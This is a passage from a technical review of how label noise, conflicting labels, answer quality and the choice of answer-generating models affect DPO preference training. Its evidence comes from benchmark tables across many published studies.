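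Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *PORT*. In their analysis of randomly flipped labels, giving suspect pairs less weight does not help near the start of training, but it helps once the model clearly separates most correctly labelled pairs. Memorized errors may therefore be one reason why three passes over UltraFeedback harmed the early Tülu 3 model, although one pass improved it.

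Raising $\beta$ fixed those Tülu 3 runs, but when Gao and colleagues trained T5-Large on data with wrong labels, a larger $\beta$ generally made no difference and sometimes lowered the win rate further. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, which limits how much it learns from correct labels as well as wrong ones.

Larger models also do worse as the share of flipped labels grows. Zhu and colleagues flipped labels in Anthropic's preference data on harmlessness, then trained models on the altered data with either ordinary DPO or their own method, PORT. PORT compares the chosen and rejected answers token by token and gives a position less weight when the rejected answer's token is unusually probable compared with the chosen answer's token. The table shows the percentage of answers that a separate safety model rated safe, and the win rate as judged by a GPT model.

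| Wrong labels | Safe answers, DPO | Safe answers, PORT | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, PORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 56% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| 30% | 42% | 55% | 56.8% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 38% | 53% | 53.4% | 65.9% |

This comparison includes neither the starting model nor a model trained on unaltered labels, so it shows that safety declined between doses but not whether DPO made the model less safe than before. Zhu and colleagues did include the starting model in another experiment, where they flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm and shifted the reward scale so that the starting model's average was zero. After DPO, Llama 2 7B scored 2.66 and Qwen3 4B scored 2.18, so both improved despite the wrong labels.

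### Finding the flipped labels

If wrong labels cause the decline, correcting them should reverse it. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, tested this by flipping between 10% and 40% of the labels at random and then trying to find the flipped pairs. Their method, PerpCorrect, uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. For an answer of $|y|$ tokens, the logarithm of the perplexity is roughly $-\log\pi(y \mid x)/|y|$. PerpCorrect compares the two answers in a pair:

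$$d = \log \text{PPL}(y_w) - \log \text{PPL}(y_l)$$

If a pair is labelled correctly, a model that has learned the right preferences should assign a higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one, which makes $d$ negative. If the label is wrong, $d$ should be positive.

This does not work with a model that has had no preference training. When Kong and colleagues computed $d$ with such a model, the values clustered around zero for both correct and flipped pairs. They then trained a helper model on about 50 pairs with labels known to be correct, and the two groups began to separate. They repeatedly retrained it on the pairs with its most confident predictions, reversing the labels of those that looked flipped. Finally, they fitted a bell curve to each group and reversed the label of every pair on the wrong side of the point where the curves crossed.

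With Llama 2 7B, the reward accuracy (the share of pairs ranked correctly) of both DPO and PPO fell significantly as the share of flipped labels grew. At every proportion tested, training on the repaired labels gave better accuracy than ordinary training or either of two losses designed for noisy labels. This is good evidence that the flipped labels caused much of the decline, although some pairs have no correct label to restore.

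### Errors that depend on the pair

Wrong labels in real datasets are unlikely to be spread at random, because labellers make more mistakes when two answers are close. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore models the chance of a flipped label separately for each pair. A small check by Zhu and colleagues is consistent with this pattern. They divided 128 human-labelled pairs by how clearly a small starting model's probabilities separated the chosen answer from the rejected one. A reward model agreed with the original label in 82.8% of the clearer pairs but only 59.4% of the closer ones.

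Gao and colleagues imitated such errors in two ways. The first method labelled the better answer as preferred with probability $\sigma(\text{gap}/\gamma)$, where the gap is the difference in true reward and a larger $\gamma$ produces more errors. With $\gamma = 1$, the label is wrong 27% of the time for a gap of 1 and 5% of the time for a gap of 3. The second method added a random error to each answer's score, as an imperfect reward model might, and labelled the pair by the altered scores.

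At the same overall error rate, the win rates for all three kinds of error did not differ significantly, even though one might expect mistakes about close pairs to do less damage because the two answers differ less. Zhu and colleagues also found no difference for ordinary DPO between random flips and flips that depended on the reward gap. With 40% of the labels wrong, 38% of the model's answers were safe in both cases.

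Some kinds of error are easier to remove than others. When Gao and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in true reward, the win rate improved for the two kinds of error that cluster in close pairs, even though the filter discarded more than half of the data. The filter did not help against random flips, which are just as common among clear pairs as among close ones. It used the same reward model that defined the true reward, an advantage no developer has with real data. PORT, which relies on the trained model's probabilities, was less effective against errors in close pairs, and its share of safe answers fell from 53% to 49%.

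None of these simulations includes systematic errors. A real judge may, for example, favour long answers throughout a dataset. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, and in each of those pairs the judge chose the worse answer because it was longer. The model can fit all of these errors by learning to write longer answers, so they do not cancel out and can do much more harm than the same number of random flips. A similarly consistent preference, for a large model's answers over a small one's, made Olmo 3 more likely to give in to mistaken users.

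This limits what we can infer about public datasets from the dose-response curve. In most of these datasets, 20 to 30% of the labels conflict with reward model scores. If those conflicts were random labeling errors, a model would probably still gain from DPO, judging by the curve. Gao et al. and Zhu et al. also scored their models with reward models, judges and a safety classifier, but did not test mathematics, coding or factual knowledge. A model trained on noisy data could keep a good win rate and still get worse in those areas.

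### Labels that conflict with one another

A label can also be right by one standard and wrong by another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, estimate that nearly 30% of the examples in UltraFeedback contain an explicit conflict, such as an answer that rates higher for honesty but lower overall. They built training sets in which each label reflected only one rated aspect, and varied how many labels conflicted with the overall preference. They ran DPO on a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained with SFT.

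The main measure was the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length. The starting model scored 14.00. DPO raised this to 21.14 when 10% of the labels conflicted, but only to 16.44 when 30% did. The extra conflicts removed about two thirds of the gain, but the trained model still beat the starting one. When 30% of the labels conflicted, training on a random 30% of the pairs gave a higher score, 18.82, than training on all of them. But the unadjusted win rates for those two runs were almost the same, so this is weak evidence that the additional pairs did harm.

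Zhang and colleagues did make the model worse by training only on the pairs with the greatest conflict. To find them, they trained a small reward model for each aspect and used it to score pairs labelled for the other aspects. For a pair labelled by aspect $k$, they calculated

$$\text{PD} = -\sum_{k' \neq k} \Delta r_{k'}$$

where $\Delta r_{k'}$ is the reward gap according to another aspect $k'$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Take a pair labelled for honesty. If the gaps for helpfulness, truthfulness and instruction-following are −0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, PD is 0.7. A positive value means that the other aspects, taken together, favour the rejected answer.

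Training on the UltraFeedback pairs with the highest PD left the model worse than before DPO. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on data from Taobao Live, Alibaba's live shopping service. In this test, a score of 1 means that a judge found the trained model as good as the starting one. The model scored 0.48 after training on the 30% of pairs with the highest PD, and 0.93 after training on the highest 50%. It scored 1.18 and 1.32 with random selections of the same sizes, and 1.33 with the full dataset.

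Judged by the other aspects, most labels in the high-PD subsets are probably wrong. The result therefore agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that DPO becomes harmful when at least half of the labels are wrong. The same pairs did less damage within the full dataset, where pairs with better labels outnumbered them.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the conflicts mainly to poor data rather than to real trade-offs between the aspects. *Helpful or Safe?* disagrees when it comes to safety. UltraFeedback's binarized version gives each prompt a single verdict, so when the more helpful answer is less safe, the label has to favour either helpfulness or safety, and neither choice is a labelling error. Filtering out such pairs also removes examples of how to make the trade-off. AlpacaEval would show little of the effect on safety, because most of its requests are everyday ones.

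### Weak answers with correct labels

A correct label guarantees only that the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates pointwise noise, meaning low-quality examples, from pairwise noise, meaning answers in the wrong order. They argue that DPO is already fairly robust to pointwise noise, but direct tests of answer quality are less reassuring.

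Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on prompts from UltraFeedback and from Open Assistant 2, a smaller collection of conversations. For each prompt they gathered five answers, some from the datasets and some from Mistral models, and ranked them with a reward model as best, high, medium, low or worst. In one series of runs they always used the best answer as the chosen one and varied the quality of the rejected answer. In another they always used the worst answer as the rejected one and varied the quality of the chosen answer. Each score is the average of three runs with different random seeds.

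| Prompts | Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 12.7 | 74.3 | 62.1 | 76.8 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Low / worst | 15.2 | 66.5 | 61.2 | 77.5 |
| Open Assistant 2 | High / worst | 17.4 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 78.2 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Best / worst | 20.9 | 72.3 | 62.8 | 78.4 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Best / high | 19.6 | 72.1 | 62.7 | 78.4 |
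| UltraFeedback | Low / worst | 25.8 | 76.5 | 61.4 | 79.3 |
| UltraFeedback | High / worst | 30.9 | 77.0 | 63.7 | 79.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Best / worst | 36.5 | 77.4 | 64.8 | 80.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Best / high | 33.6 | 76.0 | 62.5 | 79.0 |

Training with the low-quality chosen answers from Open Assistant 2 lowered the IFEval score by 7.8 points, or about 40 of its roughly 500 prompts. Every label in that run matched the reward model's ranking, so wrong labels do not explain this loss of ability. The AlpacaEval win rate rose in the same run, from 12.7 to 15.2. Even training with the best chosen answers from Open Assistant 2 left the IFEval score two points below where it started.

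Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answer matters most and that the quality of the rejected one matters much less. Their AlpacaEval results support this. With UltraFeedback prompts, the win rate varied by 10.7 points when they changed the chosen answer and by 2.9 when they changed the rejected one. But the UltraFeedback runs show no clear difference between the two on mathematics, where GSM8K scores varied by 1.8 points in both cases, or on checkable instructions, where IFEval scores varied by 1.6 points with the chosen answer and 1.4 with the rejected one.

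Using a better answer as the chosen one while keeping the worst as rejected also widens the reward gap between them, so these runs do not separate the effect of quality from that of contrast. Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback to separate the two. The table lists these datasets by the average reward of their chosen answers, where a higher (less negative) number is better.

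| Chosen answer's reward | Reward gap | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 76.9 | 64.9 | 81.2 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 76.5 | 64.7 | 81.3 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 75.1 | 64.2 | 80.5 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 74.2 | 64.0 | 80.8 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 73.8 | 61.9 | 80.5 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 72.3 | 62.6 | 78.0 |

When two datasets had equally good chosen answers, widening the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised it by only 0.8. Improving the chosen answers by about two points of reward, with the gap held near 3.5, raised the win rate by 8.7 points. IFEval scores followed the same order, and with the two weakest sets of chosen answers they fell at most two points below the starting model's 74.3. GSM8K scores stayed above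 the starting model's with every dataset.

These results seem to conflict with the Olmo 3 team's finding that making the rejected answers worse raised the average score. The size of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers may explain the difference. Pan and colleagues' smallest average gap was 1.34, while the Olmo 3 developers suspected that their newer answers hardly differed in quality. DPO has little to learn from two nearly identical answers, but making the rejected answer even worse may add little once the two clearly differ.

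Pan and colleagues also tested how much of DPO's effect is plain imitation. They kept the best answers as chosen and had the model in training write the rejected ones. At the start of such training, every pair has the same weight, and pushing down the model's own answers has no effect on average, because its probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

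Only the push towards the chosen answers remains, which is SFT. In the experiment, the two methods had nearly the same effect. On Open Assistant 2, this form of DPO lowered IFEval from 74.3 to 71.8 and MMLU from 62.1 to 60.6, while SFT on the same chosen answers lowered them to 71.5 and 60.4. The losses therefore came from copying the chosen answers, as with the instruction datasets that lower a model's scores.

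The argument holds only when the rejected answers come from the model itself. If a weaker model writes them, the effect of lowering their probability no longer averages out to zero, and the model can learn something from DPO that it would not learn from the chosen answers alone. This is consistent with the result in *Olmo 3*, where SFT on a large model's answers lowered the average score but DPO on the full pairs raised it.

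## Experiments that change which models write the answers

Since DPO can make use of a weaker model's rejected answers, perhaps the chosen answers don't have to be good, as long as the rejected ones are worse. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposed this idea, using "delta" to mean the difference in quality between the two answers. It suggests a very cheap way to make preference data, in which a small model writes every chosen answer, an even smaller one writes every rejected answer, and nobody judges either. The Olmo 3 team later used a version of this recipe. But *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that data from a single pair of models often brings little benefit and sometimes makes a model worse.

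### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model with a Chatbot Arena rating above 1100. That excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo and left only answers from models rated below the two they wanted to improve, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (1103) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1176). They then trained each Llama model in two ways, with SFT on the chosen answers and with DPO on the pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

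| Starting model | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The 8B model's IFEval score fell from 78.2 to 59.9 when it was trained to copy the weak answers, but rose to 81.1 when DPO trained it to prefer them to weaker ones. DPO's average gain of 0.6 points is small enough to be chance. Both methods used the same chosen answers, and the 8.4-point difference between their average scores is too large to be chance.

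Geng and colleagues ran a toy experiment that shows more clearly what a model learns from a preference pair in DPO. They collected answers with an exact number of bold section headings and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on them. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer when a prompt asked for bold sections.

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings written afterwards |
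|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings made the model write fewer headings, as expected. DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two made it write 81. The model had learned to add headings but not how many to write, and it put almost every word in bold. The experiment aimed to increase the number of headings, so by its own measure it succeeded. But it also shows that a tiny but consistent difference in style between preferred and rejected answers can wreck a model's answers.

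The next experiment varied general quality instead of headings. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 3B model from the same family answered the same 50,000 prompts. Training the 8B model with DPO to prefer its own answers raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3, although no chosen answer could be better than what it already wrote. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the 8B model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. These differences are small, but the two DPO runs used the same text, so the 1.1 points between them must come from the direction of the labels or from chance, not from a general benefit of preference training.

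### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved that this can work in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Each model there is a vector that answers yes-or-no questions, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to an ideal vector $\theta^*$. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of that angle for the student, the teacher that supplies the chosen answers and the teacher that supplies the rejected ones. If the teachers' vectors $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ have length 1, training moves the student on average in the direction

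$$v = \theta_c - \theta_r$$

The part of $v$ that points towards the ideal is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the first teacher is the better one, even if the student is better than both. The rest of $v$ is error. Training starts by improving the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

where $s$ measures how far the error in $v$ lines up with errors the student already makes. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so $s$ is usually close to zero. Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of such teachers improve the student.

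The condition also explains why the gain shrinks as the student improves, since $1-\alpha_0^2$ goes to zero. Its weak point is the assumption of random drawing, because real language models learn from overlapping text and share many tendencies. The errors that distinguish a large model from a small one may well be similar to the student's own.

### The recipe at full size

For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues took the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and the prompts from its preference data. In the original data, many of the answers came from large models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o judged the answers at a cost of about $10,000. For the new data, Geng and colleagues used only two small models at a time and always chose the larger model's answer. The safety column shows the average of six tests, and a higher score is safer.

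| Training pairs | Average of 11 tests | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | HumanEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 | 86.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 15.8 | 83.7 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 24.9 | 84.7 | 89.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 36.1 | 84.4 | 85.5 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 84.2 | 32.8 | 84.7 | 87.3 |

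The best of the cheap datasets matched the expensive one. Its score of 63.4 was 0.4 points higher, but that lead means little because 63.4 was the best result from five random seeds, though the Tülu 3 team also picked its best run. Even answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scores 11.4 points below the starting model, helped a little.

All four datasets lowered the HumanEval and safety scores. The largest loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering dangerous requests. After training on pairs that preferred Qwen 3B's answers to Qwen 1.5B's, the average of the three jailbreak tests fell from 90.1 to 74.7. On one of them, Do-Anything-Now, the 3B model scores 49.0 and the 1.5B model 77.7, so the preferred answers came from the less resistant model. But the original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered the jailbreak average, to 79.1, so Geng and colleagues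 suspect that the shared prompts partly caused the drop.

They also asked GPT-4o to relabel the Qwen pairs. It agreed that the larger model's answer was better 80.5% of the time. Training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 when the larger model's answer was always labeled as better. The choice of labeling method therefore made little difference when the answers stayed the same.

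To find out how large the difference in quality has to be, Geng and colleagues trained a model on each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the difference between the two models' ratings until it reached about 0.55, and then levelled off. Two datasets left the trained model worse than before. Both preferred the 72B model's answers, one over the 32B model's and the other over the 14B model's. During training on these datasets, both the preferred and the rejected answers became less probable. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the trained model's own, because training then makes good answers less likely.

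### The same recipe for mathematical reasoning

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two preference datasets for training Nemotron-8B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. For the first, they used solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, and checked that the chosen solution was right and the rejected one wrong. For the second, they used unchecked solutions from two small reasoning models, with s1-7B's as chosen and s1-3B's as rejected. DPO on either dataset improved the model's mathematics by a similar amount. SFT on the DeepSeek solutions also helped, but SFT on the s1-7B solutions made the model worse.

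They then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected answers and used stronger and stronger models for the chosen ones. Mathematics scores barely moved, while scores in science and coding, which were not in the training data, kept rising. A judge rated how well each step in an answer followed from the last, and the gap between chosen and rejected answers grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points over the series. Since the chosen answers improved as the gap grew, we can't tell from these runs whether the better answers or the wider gap helped.

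Another of Lee and colleagues' experiments is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They had one model, Nemotron-4B, write both answers in each pair, and tested all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers. The starting model scored about 71.1 in mathematics. Training it to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones raised the score to 73.0, and training it to prefer one incorrect answer over another raised it to 71.9. Even preferring incorrect answers over correct ones brought some improvement. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But if a model improves when the labels favour wrong answers, some of the gain may come simply from training on these problems. In the Llama experiment, however, reversing the labels lowered the average score. A run with random labels would show how much of the improvement doesn't depend on which answer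 is labelled as better.

Lee and colleagues also found that the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality worked about as well as all 16,500. They compared this subset only with the full set, so 5,000 random pairs might have done just as well.

### When a single pair of models is not enough

Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute. Many models had written the answers in that data, and an LLM judge had labelled them. The team kept the prompts but replaced every chosen answer with one from Qwen3-4B and every rejected answer with one from Qwen3-0.6B. They then trained six public assistants on each version of the data. The table gives the average score over seven benchmarks and how much it changed.

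| Starting model | Before | Original pairs | Single-pair data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 40.19 | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.42 | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 35.98 | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 44.48 | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.93 | +0.52 | −0.71 |
| Aya 23 8B | 37.50 | +1.77 | +0.76 |

The original pairs improved all six models, but the single-pair data made three of them worse. One of these, Qwen1.5 7B, lost 9.34 points on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and 6.10 on HumanEval.

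Some of this harm may come from the training settings. Curci and colleagues first tried the same learning rates on both versions of the data, and the generated answers often did best at the lowest, $10^{-7}$. In later runs they went as low as $10^{-8}$. When they tested four more pairs of generators on four of the models, only one of the 16 runs lowered the average, by 0.14 points. Averaged over all five pairs, though, the four models gained only 0.14 to 0.82 points, compared with 0.52 to 3.83 from the original data. The evidence that single-pair data helps less than the original data is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

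To check whether the prompts were a poor fit for these models, Curci and colleagues also trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which the Allen Institute had designed the data. The original pairs raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points from 38.75. The five single-pair datasets changed it by −0.14 points on average, with individual results between −0.88 and +0.67. The contrast was clearest on IFEval, where the original data raised the score by 7.79 points and the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.31 on average.

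### How a model's habits give the label away

Curci and colleagues blame spurious features, such as bullet points or a boxed final answer, that are more common in one model's answers than in another's. When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, these features predict the label.

Their formula says how well one habit predicts the label. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's answers that show the feature and $p_r$ the share of the rejected model's. Suppose someone guesses that the answer with the feature is the chosen one, and tosses a coin when both or neither have it. The accuracy of the guess is

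$$A = P(\text{only chosen}) + \tfrac12\big[1 - P(\text{only chosen}) - P(\text{only rejected})\big]$$

$$A = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big[P(\text{only chosen}) - P(\text{only rejected})\big]$$

Adding the probability that both answers have the feature to each term in the last bracket turns the first into $p_c$ and the second into $p_r$, and leaves the difference unchanged. If the rejected model shows the feature more often, one simply guesses the other way round, so

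$$A = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

One model might write all the chosen answers and use bullet points in 90% of them, while another writes all the rejected answers and uses bullet points in 30%. Guessing whether an answer was chosen or rejected only by whether it has bullet points would then be right 80% of the time, regardless of quality. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same pattern.

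Averaging over a whole dataset can also hide differences between the models. For example, the chosen model might use numbered lists in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its coding answers, while the rejected model does the reverse. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, each model uses lists half the time and the formula gives 0.5, no better than chance, even though it gives 0.8 within each subject. A language model can easily tell a mathematics question from a coding one, so it can treat lists as a sign of the chosen answer in mathematics and of the rejected answer in coding.

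When a pool of models writes the answers, each model supplies chosen answers for some prompts and rejected answers for others. Suppose the model with the 90% bullet-point rate supplies the chosen answer in only 60% of its pairings with the other model. The average difference is then $0.6 \times 0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, and the accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.56. This calculation assumes that bullet points don't affect the judge's choices. If the judge favors them, or if better models really do use them more, bullet points still predict the label.

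In the generated data, length was such a feature for some pairs of models but not for others.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen answer longer (%) | Median difference (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 55.25 | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 81.66 | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81.49 | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 86.96 | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 47.72 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 43.84 | −8 |

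Length can't be the full explanation, because the OLMo pairs also did badly on OLMo2-1B-SFT. Curci and colleagues therefore looked at formatting. They recorded 11 features of each answer to GSM8K questions, such as bold text and boxed results, and trained a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. Its AUROC is the chance that it scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, which is 50% for random guessing. It was 83% for an OLMo pair and 100% for a second pair they picked as an extreme case. Without a figure for the original data, it is hard to know how unusual 83% is.

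During training, models also ranked the single-pair data correctly more often than the original data, a difference of about 27%. Either a shortcut or a larger real difference in quality could make the pairs easier to rank, but the benchmarks did not improve to match, which suggests a shortcut.

### Adding more models without a judge

If shared habits are the problem, using more models should help even when nobody judges the answers. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and MBPP. For each prompt, they picked two tiers at random, drew a model from each, and labelled the higher-tier model's answer as chosen.

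| Starting model | Single pairs (average) | Nine models, no judge | Original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Three of the four models improved more than with single pairs, but all four still fell well short of their results with the original data. Most of the extra gain was on IFEval. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.11 points on that benchmark but lost 3.11 on GSM8K and 2.72 on MBPP.

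This result only partly supports the explanation. The nine models differ from the earlier ones in quality as well as number, and some pairings put a very strong model against a very weak one. Because the models are ranked by IFEval, the chosen answers also come from models that are good at IFEval. A smaller test avoids part of the problem by mixing only models from the earlier pairs. Mixing them raised the average gain for three of the four starting models and lowered it slightly for the fourth, and every change was less than half a point.

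### Several models and weaker safety

An earlier study, *More is Less* by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), appears to contradict these findings. They warn that preference data from several models weakens safety. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 10,000 prompts and varying which models wrote the answers.

The source of the answers made little difference to average scores over five general benchmarks, which were usually within a point of each other for every method. This conflicts with the abstract's claim that data from several models improves general performance. The averages can also hide large differences on individual benchmarks. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers for one Mistral model, the model scored 37 on MMLU and 50 on TruthfulQA, compared with 47 and 39 with the original UltraFeedback pairs.

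For their safety experiment, Wang and colleagues used prompts from SafeRLHF, a collection of risky requests, and then gave each trained model 100 harmful requests. They used GPT-4o to count the fully harmful answers. The table shows their results averaged over the six models.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Harmful answers (%) | Range over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer in the dataset | The model itself | 56.5 | 31–69 |
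| A larger model | The model itself | 54.8 | 33–69 |
| GPT-4o | The model itself | 53.8 | 30–66 |
| Best of six similar models | Worst of the six | 28.3 | 3–45 |
| Original pair, labelled by people | Original pair | 25.7 | 4–41 |
| Best of eleven models | Worst of the eleven | 22.2 | 4–39 |
| Best of the model's own answers | Worst of its own | 14.3 | 1–29 |

The worst results came from fixed pairings, in which one source always wrote the chosen answer and the trained model always wrote the rejected one. Pools of six or eleven models did much better. These results agree with those of Curci and colleagues where the two studies overlap, although the two titles seem to conflict. The new finding is that a model's own answers did better still, which the formula also predicts. If the same model writes both answers, $p_c$ and $p_r$ start out equal, and only the selection can make them differ.

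The training curves fit this explanation. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier separated chosen from rejected answers almost perfectly. Across all the datasets, training on pairs that were moderately hard to separate produced the safest models. When the pairs were very hard to separate, the difference between the answers may have been too small for the model to learn anything from it.

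But Wang and colleagues could not find the feature responsible. The share of harmful answers had been 51%. It was 49% when they matched the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, 60% when they stripped out stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, the standard error is about five points, so none of these changes is clearly more than noise.

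The way Wang and colleagues labelled the pairs could also explain the results. A reward model picked the best and worst answers from the pools and from the model's own attempts. In the fixed pairings, the outside answer was always labelled the better one, even if it was less safe. They also report no safety scores from before DPO, so their table ranks the methods but doesn't show whether any of them made a model less safe.

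### A model's own answers

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), a study in several languages, also supports using a model's own answers. It used two finished assistants, EuroLLM-9B and the 3-billion-parameter aya-3B, each of which wrote 64 answers to every prompt. A reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one.

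EuroLLM's scores rose by an average of 0.4 points and aya's by 0.1 after the models were trained on seven languages together. SFT on translated public answers to the same prompts lowered EuroLLM's scores by 6.3 points and aya's by 7.5. When Zhang and colleagues used answers from other models for DPO, the benefit shrank, and they conclude that the gains require on-policy data.

That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because Geng and colleagues raised Tülu 3's average by more than six points with answers from other models. It may hold for assistants that have little left to gain. The comparison with SFT is weaker evidence about the effect of who wrote the text than it seems. Aya lost 7.4 points on average even when SFT used Aya's own best answers, and the learning rate for SFT was 40 times that for DPO.

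### Which disagreement is real

*More is Less* and the study by Curci and colleagues differ mostly in wording. The substantive disagreement is over whether a single pair of models can match a varied pool with a judge, as two experiments with OLMo 2 models show. Both experiments compared single-pair data with the models' original preference data. The gains below are averages over IFEval, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and a version of MATH.

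| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | OLMo 2 7B, after SFT | OLMo 2 1B, after SFT |
| Models writing the answers | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B |
| Gain from original data | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| Gain from single-pair data | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Pairs per training step | 32 | 128 |
| Training steps | at least 3,125 | 1,000 |

The choice of tests does not explain the difference, since they cover the same four abilities. The prompts are also an unlikely cause, because the original answers to them gave a large gain in each experiment. Randomness in generating the answers is unlikely to be the cause either, because Geng and colleagues describe their Llama answers as greedy (the model always takes the most probable token), and Curci and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which is nearly greedy.

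How the studies handled overlong answers may matter more. Curci and colleagues discarded every answer that reached the length limit. Geng and colleagues noticed that their small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached it, and their rejected answers were longer on average than the chosen ones (777 tokens against 709 for the best Qwen pair). The Geng data therefore contained an obvious fault for the student to avoid, and didn't train the student to favor longer answers.

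The number of training steps may also matter. Both teams used a version of the Adam optimizer, in which the size of each step depends mostly on the learning rate and much less on the number of pairs in the step. At similar learning rates, a run with three times as many steps can change the model much more. The later study needed very low learning rates, which may have left some of its models almost unchanged.

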